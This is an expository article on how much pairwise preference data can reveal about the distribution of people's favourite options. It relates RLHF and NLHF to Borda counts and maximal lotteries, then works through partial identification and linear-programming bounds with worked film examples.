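# Inferring the possible distributions of preferences in a population from pairwise comparisons

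## What is being estimated, and what do pairwise comparisons record?

In a pairwise comparison, an evaluator sees two options and says which one they prefer. Recommendation services can learn from such judgements about films, and developers of large language models collect many of them by showing people two responses to the same prompt. The developers usually pool the answers of many evaluators and record, for each pair, the share of people who chose each option. The pooled data do not show how many people prefer a given option to all the others, which a system that has to serve the whole population may need.

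*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asks how much can be inferred about the missing figure from the pooled answers, and how a system should behave given the remaining uncertainty. The paper belongs partly to machine learning and partly to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual rankings into a group decision.

### One hundred evaluators and three films

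Suppose 100 evaluators rank three films, A, B and C. Kim and colleagues use a population with the same shares in one of their proofs.

| Ranking, best to worst | Evaluators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 |
| B, A, C | 45 |
| C, A, B | 25 |

This table is a *profile*, which gives the share of the population that holds each complete ranking of the alternatives. The other three possible rankings have a share of zero.

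The *pairwise preference function* P gives the share of evaluators who prefer one alternative to another. To find P(A≻B) from the profile, we add the shares of all rankings that place A above B. The 30 evaluators in the top row and the 25 in the bottom row rank A above B, so P(A≻B) = 0.55. The *top-choice share* w_i is the total share of the rankings that start with alternative i.

| | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Ranked first by (w) |
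|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |

Someone who collects pairwise comparisons sees the middle three columns. The last column stays hidden.

A *policy* π is the set of probabilities with which a system chooses each alternative. The system has no information about which of the 100 evaluators it is serving, so it uses the same policy for everyone and cannot give each of them their favourite film. It can, for example, choose film A 30% of the time.

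The phrase "preference distribution" can mean the whole profile or only the vector w, which is much smaller. With M alternatives there are M! possible rankings, so a profile contains M! − 1 free numbers (the shares must add up to one). P contains one number for each pair, M(M−1)/2 in all, and w contains M − 1 free numbers. For three films the counts are 5, 3 and 2. For the 20 films in an experiment by Kim and colleagues they are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, 190 and 19. The profile cannot be recovered from 190 numbers. Recovering w looks far more feasible by this count, although P does not in general determine w either.

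Kim and colleagues aim to estimate w, which is a coarse target because it depends only on top choices. If the 25 evaluators who favour C ranked B second instead of third, w would not change, but P(A≻B) would fall from 0.55 to 0.30 and B would beat both of its rivals. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of proportionality leaves out lower-ranked preferences.

### How developers normally use the comparisons

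The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The standard reward model comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which, in the account in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives each alternative a latent strength and treats observed preferences as a noisy reflection of those strengths. If the strength of alternative i is exp(r_i), where r_i is its reward, the model puts the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

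σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Developers choose the rewards that make the collected answers most probable. With unlimited data and equal weight on every pair, this means maximising

L(r) = Σ_(i<j) [P(i≻j) log σ(r_i − r_j) + P(j≻i) log σ(r_j − r_i)].

At the maximum the derivative with respect to each r_i is zero, which gives

Σ_(j≠i) P(i≻j) = Σ_(j≠i) σ(r_i − r_j).

The left side is the *Borda score* of alternative i, which is the average number of alternatives that evaluators rank below i. If r_i > r_k, then σ(r_i − r_j) > σ(r_k − r_j) for any third alternative j, and σ(r_i − r_k) > 1/2 > σ(r_k − r_i). The right side is therefore larger for i than for k, and so is the Borda score. Equal rewards give equal scores by the same reasoning, so the fitted rewards and the Borda scores rank the alternatives in the same order.

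Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the identity behind this argument to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the equivalence for RLHF with evaluators who disagree. They pointed out that the answers depend on who the evaluator is, but the reward model never receives that information because developers combine the data anonymously. Fitting the reward model to the combined data merges the disagreement by Borda count.

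For the three films, the Borda scores are 1.30 for A, 1.20 for B and 0.50 for C. Solving the equations above with r_C = 0 gives rewards of about 1.17 for A and 1.03 for B. The fitted model predicts that 53.6% of evaluators prefer A to B, 76.4% prefer A to C and 73.6% prefer B to C. The true shares are 55%, 75% and 75%. Although each prediction is slightly off, the predicted shares preferring a film to each of the other two still add up to its Borda score.

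If the developers then maximise only reward, the system chooses A every time, though only 30 of the 100 evaluators rank A first. In practice they add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. With a weight λ on that penalty, the best policy makes π_i proportional to the reference probability of i times exp(r_i/λ). The penalty spreads the choices out, but with a uniform reference and λ = 1, the policy chooses A roughly 46% of the time, B 40% and C 14%, while the top-choice shares are 30%, 45% and 25%. The policy still chooses A more often than B, though more evaluators rank B first, and no value of λ will correct this, because A has the higher reward.

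The condition about equal weights matters because changing the weights can change which alternative scores highest. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last; three rank blue first, red second and green last. The Borda totals are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so RLHF favours red, although three of the five people like blue best. Red leads because everyone ranks it above green. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda result for any distribution over the candidates in the comparisons, where an alternative's score is its chance of beating a rival drawn from that distribution. In the colour example, blue overtakes red when green makes up less than a fifth of the draws, even though nobody's preferences have changed. *Nash Learning from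 Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point in general terms, that a reward model depends on the distribution of responses in its training data.

The equivalence also requires that each alternative can have any reward, but real reward models compute their scores from shared parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the linear case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response. In that case, the fitted reward can rank one response above another that every evaluator prefers.

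Before fitting a model, some developers reduce the answers on each pair to the majority's verdict, a practice that Halpern and colleagues report in many prominent systems. For the films, this would leave only the facts that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, with no way to tell a majority of 55 from one of 75. Inferring how many people hold a view requires the shares themselves, so data in this form are of little use for it.

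### Choosing a policy by a game

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which does without the reward. They work directly with P, which they read as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another, and set up a game on it. Two players each choose a policy. A response drawn from the first player's policy meets a response drawn from the second player's, and the first player's payoff is the probability that a random evaluator prefers the first response. The NLHF policy is the one whose worst result against any opponent is best:

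π* = argmax_π min_π′ Σ_(i,j) π_i π′_j P(i≻j), with P(i≻i) = 1/2.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the solution is a *maximal lottery*, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed later.

A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other by majority, and the maximal lottery gives it probability one. Film A beats B by 55 to 45 and C by 75 to 25, so NLHF always chooses A, as does unregularised RLHF. In the colour example, blue beats both rivals by three votes to two, so NLHF chooses blue, but unregularised RLHF does not.

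Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose that in a different population, 45 people rank the same films A, B, C, 30 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle: A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability 50%, B with 10% and C with 40%, whereas their top-choice shares are 45%, 30% and 25%. In a three-way cycle, each alternative's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the *other two*. B gets little because C's margin over A is small. These probabilities are chosen to make the policy hard to beat, and they have no fixed connection with how many people hold each view.

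### A split of 51 to 49

Suppose 51% of evaluators prefer the first of two alternatives and 49% prefer the second. The Bradley–Terry rewards then differ by log(51/49), about 0.04. Without regularisation, RLHF picks the alternative with the higher reward, and NLHF picks the Condorcet winner, so both choose the first alternative every time. If two evaluators in a hundred switched from the first to the second, both methods would choose the second every time. Kim and colleagues begin their case against the two methods with a similar example, and they object that the result is both one-sided and unstable.

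A *random dictatorship* instead draws one evaluator at random and chooses that evaluator's favourite, so π = w. In the same population, it picks the first alternative 51% of the time, and switching two evaluators from one alternative to the other moves the policy by two percentage points.

With two alternatives, the pairwise data fully determine the distribution of preferences, because w_1 is P(1≻2). Anyone with the data can therefore run a random dictatorship. Regularised RLHF with a uniform reference and λ = 1 reproduces its result, a policy of exactly 51 to 49. But if λ falls to 0.01, the first alternative's probability rises above 98%, and with three alternatives λ = 1 no longer reproduces the shares, as in the film example.

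Whether a system should split its answers 51 to 49 depends largely on what the disagreement is about and how often the system has to choose. If it answers the same question many thousands of times and always gives the majority's answer, 49% of people never get their favourite. On matters of taste, such as what to recommend or which style to write in, there seems to be little reason to always favour the larger group. Halpern and colleagues add that, over repeated use, sampling from a mixture of views counters the tendency of trained models to repeat a few high-reward responses.

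Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a higher-stakes case, in which a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the assistant to say less about it. This helps most users slightly, at a great loss to the poorer students. The example is a good argument against letting the majority decide everything, but not quite one for proportionality. If a fifth of the customers wanted the information, a random dictatorship would supply it in one answer out of five, regardless of who asked. Siththaranjan and colleagues judge by expected benefit, and by that standard the assistant should always supply it. Their example depends on how much people care, which neither w nor P measures.

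There is also a serious case for following the majority. Maura-Rivero and colleagues hold that when most people rank an option first, a language model should return that option, and they cite the old view that a Condorcet winner is a consensus choice. In the three-film example, every evaluator ranks A first or second, and 75 out of 100 rank C last. A random dictatorship nevertheless shows C a quarter of the time and A, the obvious compromise, only 30% of the time. And if evaluators disagree because some of them are mistaken, say about whether a piece of code works, a proportional policy reproduces their mistakes at the rate they make them. Proportionality is attractive where views differ legitimately and the system chooses many times, but it is much harder to defend for a single decision that binds everyone or for a question with a correct answer. In general, a policy cannot fully achieve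 both proportionality and majority rule.

### Assumptions

The analysis assumes cleaner conditions than any real data set offers. Every evaluator ranks all the alternatives, with no ties and no cycles in which one person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles can still appear in the pooled data, as they did above.

Kim and colleagues also assume that evaluators answer truthfully and without error, so P(A≻B) is the share of people who prefer A. Without this assumption, P(A≻B) = 0.55 could come from 55 people in a hundred who firmly prefer A, or from a hundred nearly indifferent people who each choose A with probability 0.55. The Bradley–Terry model, taken literally, describes the second case.

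The analyst knows P exactly for every pair. This requires unlimited data, and the people who compare each pair must be representative of the whole population. If the people comparing A with B were mostly those who like A, the measured share would describe them rather than the population.

Finally, the data do not record who gave which answer. If they did, we could find w_A directly by counting the people who chose A over both B and C, since A is their favourite. Anonymous data give only the separate proportions P(A≻B) and P(A≻C), which do not show how many people chose A both times.

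## Why can the comparisons not single out one distribution?

Two populations can answer every pairwise question in the same proportions and still have different favourites. Kim and colleagues prove this with an example of three alternatives. The table adapts their example to films, with 90 evaluators in each population.

| Ranking, best to worst | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 60 |
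| B, A, C | 30 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 |

Pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the following two populations of 90 evaluators, even though their top choices differ. In Population 1, 30 evaluators hold each of the rankings A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. In Population 2, 60 evaluators hold the ranking A, B, C and 30 hold C, B, A. In both populations, 60 evaluators prefer A to B, 60 prefer A to C, and 60 prefer B to C, so P(A≻B) = P(A≻C) = P(B≻C) = 2/3. The same 60 people form all three majorities in Population 2, but not in Population 1. The top-choice shares of A, B and C are 1/3 each in Population 1, and 2/3, 0 and 1/3 in Population 2.

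The populations differ in how these groups overlap, which P does not show. In Population 2, the people who prefer A to B are the same people who prefer A to C. In Population 1, only 30 people belong to both groups.

We can turn Population 1 into Population 2 by letting evaluators trade answers. For example, one evaluator might rank the films B, A, C and another might rank them C, A, B. If they trade their answers on A against B and keep the others, the first evaluator ranks the films A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A. The totals for every pair stay the same, but their favourites change from B and C to A and C. Thirty trades of this kind produce Population 2.

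The population of 100 in the previous section allows the same trade. Its top-choice shares were 30% for A, 45% for B and 25% for C. After 25 trades, 55 evaluators rank the films A, B, C, 20 rank them B, A, C and 25 rank them C, B, A. The pairwise shares are still 55%, 75% and 75%, but the top-choice shares are now 55%, 20% and 25%, and A has replaced B as the most common favourite.

### More answers of the same kind

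A larger sample does not help. Suppose each answer comes from a newly drawn evaluator and the developers do not record who gave it. A question about A and B then produces the answer "A" with probability 2/3 in either population, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Every possible data set is equally probable under both populations, so no statistical test can separate them. Someone who thought Population 1 twice as likely as Population 2 before seeing any data should still think so after a million answers. The extra answers only make the estimate of P more precise.

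Econometricians call this *partial identification*: even unlimited data narrow a quantity only to a set of values.

A rule that uses only P therefore cannot carry out a random dictatorship. It receives the same input from both populations and must return the same policy, but a random dictatorship would need a different policy for each. The best compromise between these two populations chooses A half the time, B a sixth of the time and C a third of the time. Whichever population is real, this policy puts a sixth of the probability on the wrong film. The difficulty comes entirely from the data, because anyone who could ask a randomly drawn evaluator for their favourite could run a random dictatorship.

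### Counting equations

Each pairwise share is a sum of ranking shares, so each pair gives one linear equation for the unknown profile. This leaves two of the profile's five free numbers undetermined with three films, and 17 of 23 with four. *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings* (2016) also concludes that, because each pair contributes a single number, recovering the full distribution of rankings from pairs requires some additional assumption about its structure.

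Some plausible assumptions are too weak to determine the profile. Kim and colleagues discuss a 2024 paper by Tatli, Chen and Vinayak that places alternatives and evaluators in a common space and assumes that each evaluator prefers the nearer of two alternatives. If the space has enough dimensions to allow every ranking, more than one profile can fit the same pooled comparisons.

P does not generally determine the top-choice shares, even though 20 films give 190 equations and only 19 unknown shares. P determines a sum of ranking shares, such as w_A, in every population only if the sum stays the same under every change to the profile that preserves P. The trade between two evaluators preserves P but changes their favourites, so the top-choice shares fail this test when there are three or more alternatives. P can still determine the shares in particular populations. For instance, if everyone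 prefers A to each of its rivals, we can tell from P that A is everyone's favourite.

At the other extreme, suppose that the evaluators split evenly on every pair of 20 films. The films might be equally popular, each ranked first by 5% of evaluators. But Kim and colleagues describe another population with the same P, in which half of the evaluators rank one film first and the other half rank it last. That film is the favourite of 50%, and each of the others can be the favourite of about 2.6%. The population could also consist of two equal camps with exactly opposite rankings, so that two films take all the first places. Evenly split comparisons are therefore compatible with both patternless opinions and complete polarisation.

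### What P determines

The two populations of 90 agree on several quantities that developers commonly use.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda scores of A, B, C | 1.33, 1.00, 0.67 | 1.33, 1.00, 0.67 |
| Condorcet winner | A | A |
| Win rate of always choosing A against a uniform policy | 61% | 61% |
| Evaluators who rank A, B, C first | 30, 30, 30 | 60, 0, 30 |
| Evaluators who rank A, B, C last | 0, 30, 60 | 30, 0, 60 |

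The Borda score is a sum of pairwise shares, so P determines it. P therefore also determines each alternative's average position, which is M minus its Borda score. But the average position doesn't show how much evaluators disagree about an alternative. Film B has an average position of 2 in both populations, although everyone in Population 2 ranks it second, while in Population 1 a third of the evaluators rank it first, a third second and a third last.

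A policy's *win rate* is the probability that a random evaluator prefers its choice to that of a comparison policy. Developers often use win rates to compare language models. The win rate is the payoff in the NLHF game, so it can be computed from P alone. A policy that always chooses A has a win rate of 61% against a uniform policy in both populations, but A is the first choice of only one third of Population 1, compared with two thirds of Population 2. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy gives most people their first choice.

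P also does not determine which opinions occur together in the same people. Suppose half of a population ranks four films A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D. If the two halves swap their preferences between C and D, the rankings become A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, and nobody who prefers A to B prefers C to D. The pairwise shares are the same, and this time so are the top-choice shares. P therefore cannot be used, even with w, to tell whether disagreements on different subjects divide people into the same camps.

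Comparisons also do not record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons do not in general reveal which alternative has the higher average benefit. Suppose one alternative is worth 0 to everyone, and a second is worth either 3 to half of the people and −1 to the rest, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest. The evaluators split evenly in both cases, but the second alternative's average value is 1 in the first case and −1 in the other. Complete rankings from every evaluator would not remove this ambiguity, because rankings do not record intensity either.

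### Voting rules that need only pairwise tallies

Social choice theorists have long sorted voting rules by the information they require. Peter Fishburn drew up a classification in 1977, and Kim and colleagues use his label C2 for the rules that a pairwise learning algorithm can implement. The Borda count and maximal lotteries both qualify, which is why RLHF and NLHF can carry them out. So do three other well-known methods:

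- Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals an alternative beats by majority.
- Kemeny's rule, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise answers.
- The minimax rule, which picks the alternative whose worst pairwise result is least bad.

Copeland's rule needs only the majority's verdict on each pair, so it would survive the practice of discarding the shares.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use trades like the ones above to describe which rules need only P. They call a rule *comparison-anonymous* if its outcome never changes when two people swap some of their answers and both remain consistent. Ordinary anonymity is weaker, since it requires only that the outcome stay the same when two people swap their entire rankings. Swaps leave P unchanged, so any rule that uses only P is comparison-anonymous. They also state the converse, that every comparison-anonymous rule for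 ranking the alternatives can be computed from P alone.

Once developers have estimated P, they can switch from Borda to pairwise majority, or to any other rule of this kind, without collecting new answers. But P is not enough for some other rules, such as *plurality*, which elects the alternative with the most first places. A trade can change which alternative that is, as it did in the population of 100.

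### Longer questions

A comparison of two films is the shortest question that can reveal a preference, but evaluators could instead rank three or ten at a time. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) studies whether such rankings would reveal the plurality winner. Part of the motivation came from online platforms such as Polis, which show each participant only some of the opinions that others have submitted.

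In their model, an algorithm picks a set of at most t of the M candidates and learns the exact share of the population that holds each ranking of that set. It can ask any number of these questions and base each on earlier answers, but it cannot link one person's answers across questions. They proved that for every t smaller than M, no algorithm can guarantee finding a plurality winner with probability above 1/M, which a random guess already achieves. In the worst case, even knowing exactly how the population ranks every set of M − 1 candidates is not enough to beat a random guess.

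Their proof starts from a population in which two candidates, a and b, are always adjacent in the ranking. A fair coin toss places each of the other M − 2 candidates above or below the pair, and the candidates on each side are in random order. Candidate a comes before b if the number of candidates above them is even, and after b if it is odd. Candidate a is first only when all the others are below, which has probability 1/2^(M−2). Candidate b is never first, because zero is even. Swapping a and b throughout gives a second population, in which b is sometimes first and a never is.

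Any question that leaves out a candidate gets the same answers from both populations:

- If the question omits a or b, the answers cannot reveal which of the two came first, and the populations differ in nothing else.
- If it omits some other candidate, that candidate was equally likely to be above or below. The number above was then equally likely to be even or odd, so a precedes b half the time in both populations.

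With three candidates, half of one of these populations ranks them a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. In the other population, half rank them b, a, c and half rank them c, a, b. These are the two film evaluators' rankings before and after their trade.

Halpern and colleagues then mix relabelled copies of the two populations to construct M populations, each with a different plurality winner. All M populations give the same answers to every incomplete question, as if each ranking were equally common, so the algorithm can only guess the winner. The same limit of 1/M applies to the *single transferable vote*, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places.

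This result describes the worst case, which is mild for long questions. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (Doignon and Saito, 2022) sets out a formula that can be used to measure it. For any alternative a, the evaluators fall into 2^(M−1) classes according to which rivals they rank below a. The formula gives the size of each class by alternately adding and subtracting the shares of evaluators who would choose a from menus of different sizes. Rankings of every set of M − 1 alternatives reveal all these shares except w_a, the share who would choose a from the full menu.

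If w_a rose by δ while the other shares stayed fixed, half of the classes would grow by δ and half would shrink by δ. No class can fall below zero, and the classes together make up the whole population, so δ cannot exceed 1/2^(M−2). This limit is one half for three films and about four in a million for 20 films, so with 20 films the plurality winner could be in doubt only if first place were almost tied. Pairs are far less informative. In the evenly split example with 20 films, a single film's share could be either 5% or 50%.

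Halpern and colleagues also worked out which *positional scoring rules* a given length of question can support. These rules award a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking. The algorithm can count how often a candidate finishes in place k across all the sets of t candidates. Someone who ranks the candidate jth overall puts it in place k in

C(j−1, k−1) · C(M−j, t−k)

of those sets, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The k−1 candidates ahead of it must come from the j−1 that this person ranks higher, and the t−k behind it from the M−j ranked lower. Each k from 1 to t gives one list of points for the M positions. The rules that questions of size t can support are exactly the weighted sums of these t lists. For any other scoring rule, an algorithm can again guarantee no more than 1/M.

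For pairs, one list awards M−j points, the number of rivals ranked below the candidate, and the other awards j−1, the number ranked above. Weighted sums of the two lists yield only the Borda count, the reverse Borda count and the rule that scores everyone equally. So the Borda count is the only sensible scoring rule that can be computed from pairwise data.

With four candidates and questions about three at a time, the lists are (3, 1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3). The answers now determine the candidates' scores under a rule that gives three points for first place and one for second, but still not under plurality, whose list is (1, 0, 0, 0).

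Even when pairwise comparisons can identify a winner, the number of pairs needed depends on the type of winner. In the worst case, a deterministic algorithm must learn the results for all 190 pairs of 20 films to be certain which is the Borda winner. Finding a Condorcet winner takes at most 34 pairs. A knockout tournament leaves only one film that could be the Condorcet winner, and the algorithm then compares that film with the rivals it has not yet faced. Halpern and colleagues credit this method to Ariel Procaccia.

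## Which distributions remain possible?

A vector of top-choice shares is *feasible* if some profile has those shares and also reproduces every pairwise share in P. The *feasible set*, which Kim and colleagues write as W(P), contains all such vectors. For the 100 evaluators in the first example, it includes both the top-choice shares before the trades and those after.

To describe the whole set, Kim and colleagues sort the evaluators by their favourite. Everyone in group i ranks alternative i first, so within that group i wins all its comparisons unanimously. Let P_i be the pairwise preference function of group i. The group makes up a share w_i of the population, so P is a weighted average:

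P = w_1 P_1 + w_2 P_2 + … + w_M P_M, with P_i(i≻j) = 1 for every rival j.

They prove that w is feasible exactly when P can be split up in this way, with each P_i coming from some profile.

If w is feasible, grouping the evaluators by their favourite gives the functions P_i. If nobody favours i, P_i has weight zero and can come from any ranking that starts with i. Conversely, suppose suitable functions P_i exist. Each comes from a profile in which every ranking starts with i, because any evaluators who put j above i would make P_i(i≻j) less than 1. Mixing the M profiles in the proportions w_i reproduces P, and a share w_i of the mixture ranks i first, so w is feasible.

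W(P) is hard to compute because each P_i must come from a profile. Without this requirement, the members of a group could have cyclic preferences among the alternatives below their favourite, and the condition would reduce to the simple upper bounds in the next section.

### The complete answer for three films

We can find W(P) by hand when there are only three films. Anyone who prefers B to C either ranks B first or ranks the films A, B, C, so the share with the ranking A, B, C is P(B≻C) − w_B. The same reasoning gives the shares of the other five rankings. The table shows three profiles, calculated with these formulas, that fit the pairwise shares in the population of 100.

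| Ranking | Share of evaluators | w = (30, 45, 25) | w = (55, 20, 25) | w = (55, 45, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | P(B≻C) − w_B | 30 | 55 | 30 |
| A, C, B | P(C≻B) − w_C | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| B, A, C | P(A≻C) − w_A | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| B, C, A | P(C≻A) − w_C | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| C, A, B | P(A≻B) − w_A | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | P(B≻A) − w_B | 0 | 25 | 0 |

A vector w is feasible if none of the six shares is negative. Here, that means A has at most 55% of the first places, B at most 45% and C at most 25%. Since the first-place shares add up to 100%, A must also have at least 30% and B at least 20%, while C may have none. The feasible set is a triangle, and the three profiles in the table are its corners.

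The comparisons show that at least 30% of evaluators like A best and at most 25% like C best. They don't show whether A or B is the most common favourite, or whether anyone likes C best. The midpoints of the three ranges (42.5%, 32.5% and 12.5%) can't be used together as estimates, because they add up to only 87.5%.

### The linear programme

With four or more alternatives, P and w together no longer fix the profile, so we have to search for one. Let x_r be the share of the population that holds ranking r. The conditions are

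x_r ≥ 0 for every ranking r,

Σ_r x_r = 1,

Σ_(r with i above j) x_r = P(i≻j) for every pair i, j,

and the top-choice share of i is w_i = Σ_(r with i first) x_r.

Every line is linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly. Minimising and maximising w_i give the smallest and largest shares of first places that alternative i could have. Every value in between is also possible, because any mixture of two profiles that reproduce P also reproduces P, and their first-place shares mix in the same proportions.

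The same argument shows that W(P) is *convex*, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its members. Convexity sometimes gives us the set without any computation, as with the 20 films where evaluators split evenly on every pair. No film can be the favourite of more than half the evaluators, because half prefer any given rival. Any two films can each be the favourite of half the evaluators, as in the two opposite camps described earlier. Mixtures of such populations produce every distribution in which no film has more than 50% of first places, so W(P) consists of exactly those distributions.

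In that example, each film's share ranges from 0% to 50%, but the shares cannot all be zero. The ranges describe each alternative separately, so a question about several alternatives needs its own programme. To test a particular vector, we fix all the w_i and check whether any profile remains possible. To see whether B could be more popular than A, we maximise w_B − w_A. For the population of 100, this difference ranges from −35 to +15 percentage points.

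### Which pairwise shares can a population produce?

If no profile reproduces P, the linear programme has no solution and W(P) is empty, so it is useful to know which P a profile can reproduce.

If everyone in a population holds the same ranking, every pairwise share is 0 or 1. Any other profile is a weighted average of such populations, so the possible P fill a flat-sided solid with one corner for each ranking, called the *linear ordering polytope*. Each of its flat sides, or *facets*, corresponds to a linear inequality, and P comes from some profile exactly when it satisfies all of these inequalities.

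The best-known are the *triangle inequalities*. For any three alternatives,

P(i≻j) + P(j≻k) + P(k≻i) ≤ 2.

An evaluator with a consistent ranking must agree with one or two of the statements "I prefer i to j", "I prefer j to k" and "I prefer k to i", because agreeing with all three or none would form a cycle. The shares of evaluators who agree with each statement must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. If 80% of evaluators appeared to agree with each statement, the sum would be 2.4, and no population of consistent evaluators could have produced the data.

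When a triangle inequality holds with equality, it can remove the uncertainty about w. In the cyclic population from the first section, 70% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A. These shares add up to 2, so every evaluator agrees with exactly two of the statements. The 45% who do not prefer C to A must rank the films A, B, C. Likewise, 30% must rank them B, C, A and 25% must rank them C, A, B. P therefore determines the entire profile, even though the majority preferences form a cycle, and W(P) is a single point. Weaker cycles determine less. If 60% agreed with each statement, the share of evaluators whose favourite is a given film could be anywhere from 20% to 40%.

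For up to five alternatives, P comes from some profile if it satisfies the triangle inequalities and no share is negative. Six alternatives require further conditions. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) collects the known counts.

| Alternatives | Inequalities needed | Different kinds, ignoring names |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | 40 | 2 |
| 6 | 910 | 5 |
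| 7 | 87,472 | 27 |
| 8 | at least 488,602,996 | at least 12,231 |

Only 70 of the 910 inequalities for six alternatives belong to the two familiar kinds. Shares can satisfy all 70 even when no distribution of preferences could produce them. For example, suppose the alternatives are three films and a remake of each. All evaluators prefer each original to the remakes of the other two films, and they split evenly on every other pair. These shares satisfy every triangle inequality.

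Someone who prefers the remake of A to the original A also prefers the original B to the remake of A, and the original A to the remake of B. They must therefore prefer the original B to its remake and, for the same reason, the original C to its remake. So each evaluator can prefer at most one remake to its own original, and the percentages of evaluators who prefer each remake to its original cannot add up to more than 100%. In the supposed data they add up to 150%, so no profile fits.

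### Pairs and larger menus

These questions are much older than learning from human feedback. Doignon and Saito trace them to the *random utility model* that Block and Marschak introduced in 1960. In this model, a person assigns a utility to every alternative and chooses the available one with the highest utility. The utilities are random and can have any joint distribution. Only their order affects the choice, so if we ignore ties, the model amounts to a distribution over rankings.

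Psychologists use the model to test whether people's preferences are transitive. In *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) describe the distribution as one decision maker's changing state of mind, with a new ranking drawn for each question. The mathematics is the same for a population in which each person has a fixed ranking, so interpreting w as shares of people still requires assuming that evaluators answer without error.

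A complete and usable description exists for richer data, where we know what share of evaluators would choose each alternative from every possible menu, including menus of three or more. The formula from the previous section then gives, for each alternative i and each set of rivals, the share of evaluators who rank exactly those rivals below i. These shares cannot be negative. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that if none of them is negative and the choice shares for each menu add up to one, some distribution over rankings explains all the data.

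For three films, the six formulas in the earlier table give these shares for sets of one rival. The only menu larger than a pair contains all three films, and w is the unknown vector of shares who choose each film from it. With four alternatives, there are also four unobserved menus of three, so a vector w is feasible only if we can find shares for all these menus that satisfy every condition.

Nobody has found a comparable description for pairs alone. According to Doignon and Saito, Fishburn and Falmagne showed in 1989 that no finite set of simple conditions suffices for every number of alternatives. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023), in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*, state that finding a complete list of conditions with no redundancies has been an open problem since the 1980s. They solve a related problem, in which some alternatives' choice shares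 are always missing, and give an efficient algorithm for computing the exact range of the missing shares. But their method requires that whenever the data cover a menu, they also cover every larger menu containing it. Pairwise data don't meet this requirement because they cover only menus of two.

Kim and colleagues call the conditions on P "Block–Marschak inequalities", but the random utility literature normally uses that name for the conditions on larger menus, which cannot be checked with pairwise comparisons alone.

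### The cost of an exact answer

The linear programme avoids the long list of inequalities, but it needs a variable for every ranking. It has 24 variables and seven equations with four alternatives, and 3,628,800 variables and 46 equations with ten.

Davis-Stober and colleagues found a more compact version that is still exact. Think of a ranking as built from the bottom up: start with an empty set, add the least-liked alternative, then the next, and continue until the set is full. Every ranking is a path through a network whose nodes are the sets. Let f(S, i) be the share of evaluators for whom S is exactly the set of alternatives ranked below i. In the network, f(S, i) is the flow from S to the set that also includes i. A total flow of one leaves the empty set, and at each intermediate set the flow in equals the flow out. The quantities of interest are again sums:

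P(i≻j) = Σ_(S containing j but not i) f(S, i), and w_i = f(all alternatives except i, i).

By a standard theorem, any such flow splits into paths, so every solution corresponds to at least one distribution over rankings. The flows are also Falmagne's shares, which are now unknowns in the programme.

| Alternatives | Variables, one per ranking | Variables in the network | Most rankings that a solution needs |
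|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 32 | 7 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 5,120 | 46 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 10,485,760 | 191 |

The network has M·2^(M−1) variables. For ten alternatives this is a small problem for modern software, but for 20 it is very large, with about a million equations to balance the flows. Davis-Stober and colleagues report that any exact reformulation of this kind needs at least (3/2)^⌊M/2⌋ inequalities, however many extra variables we introduce, so exponential growth is unavoidable. For 20 alternatives this bound is only about 58, so it does not rule out smaller programmes than theirs at that size.

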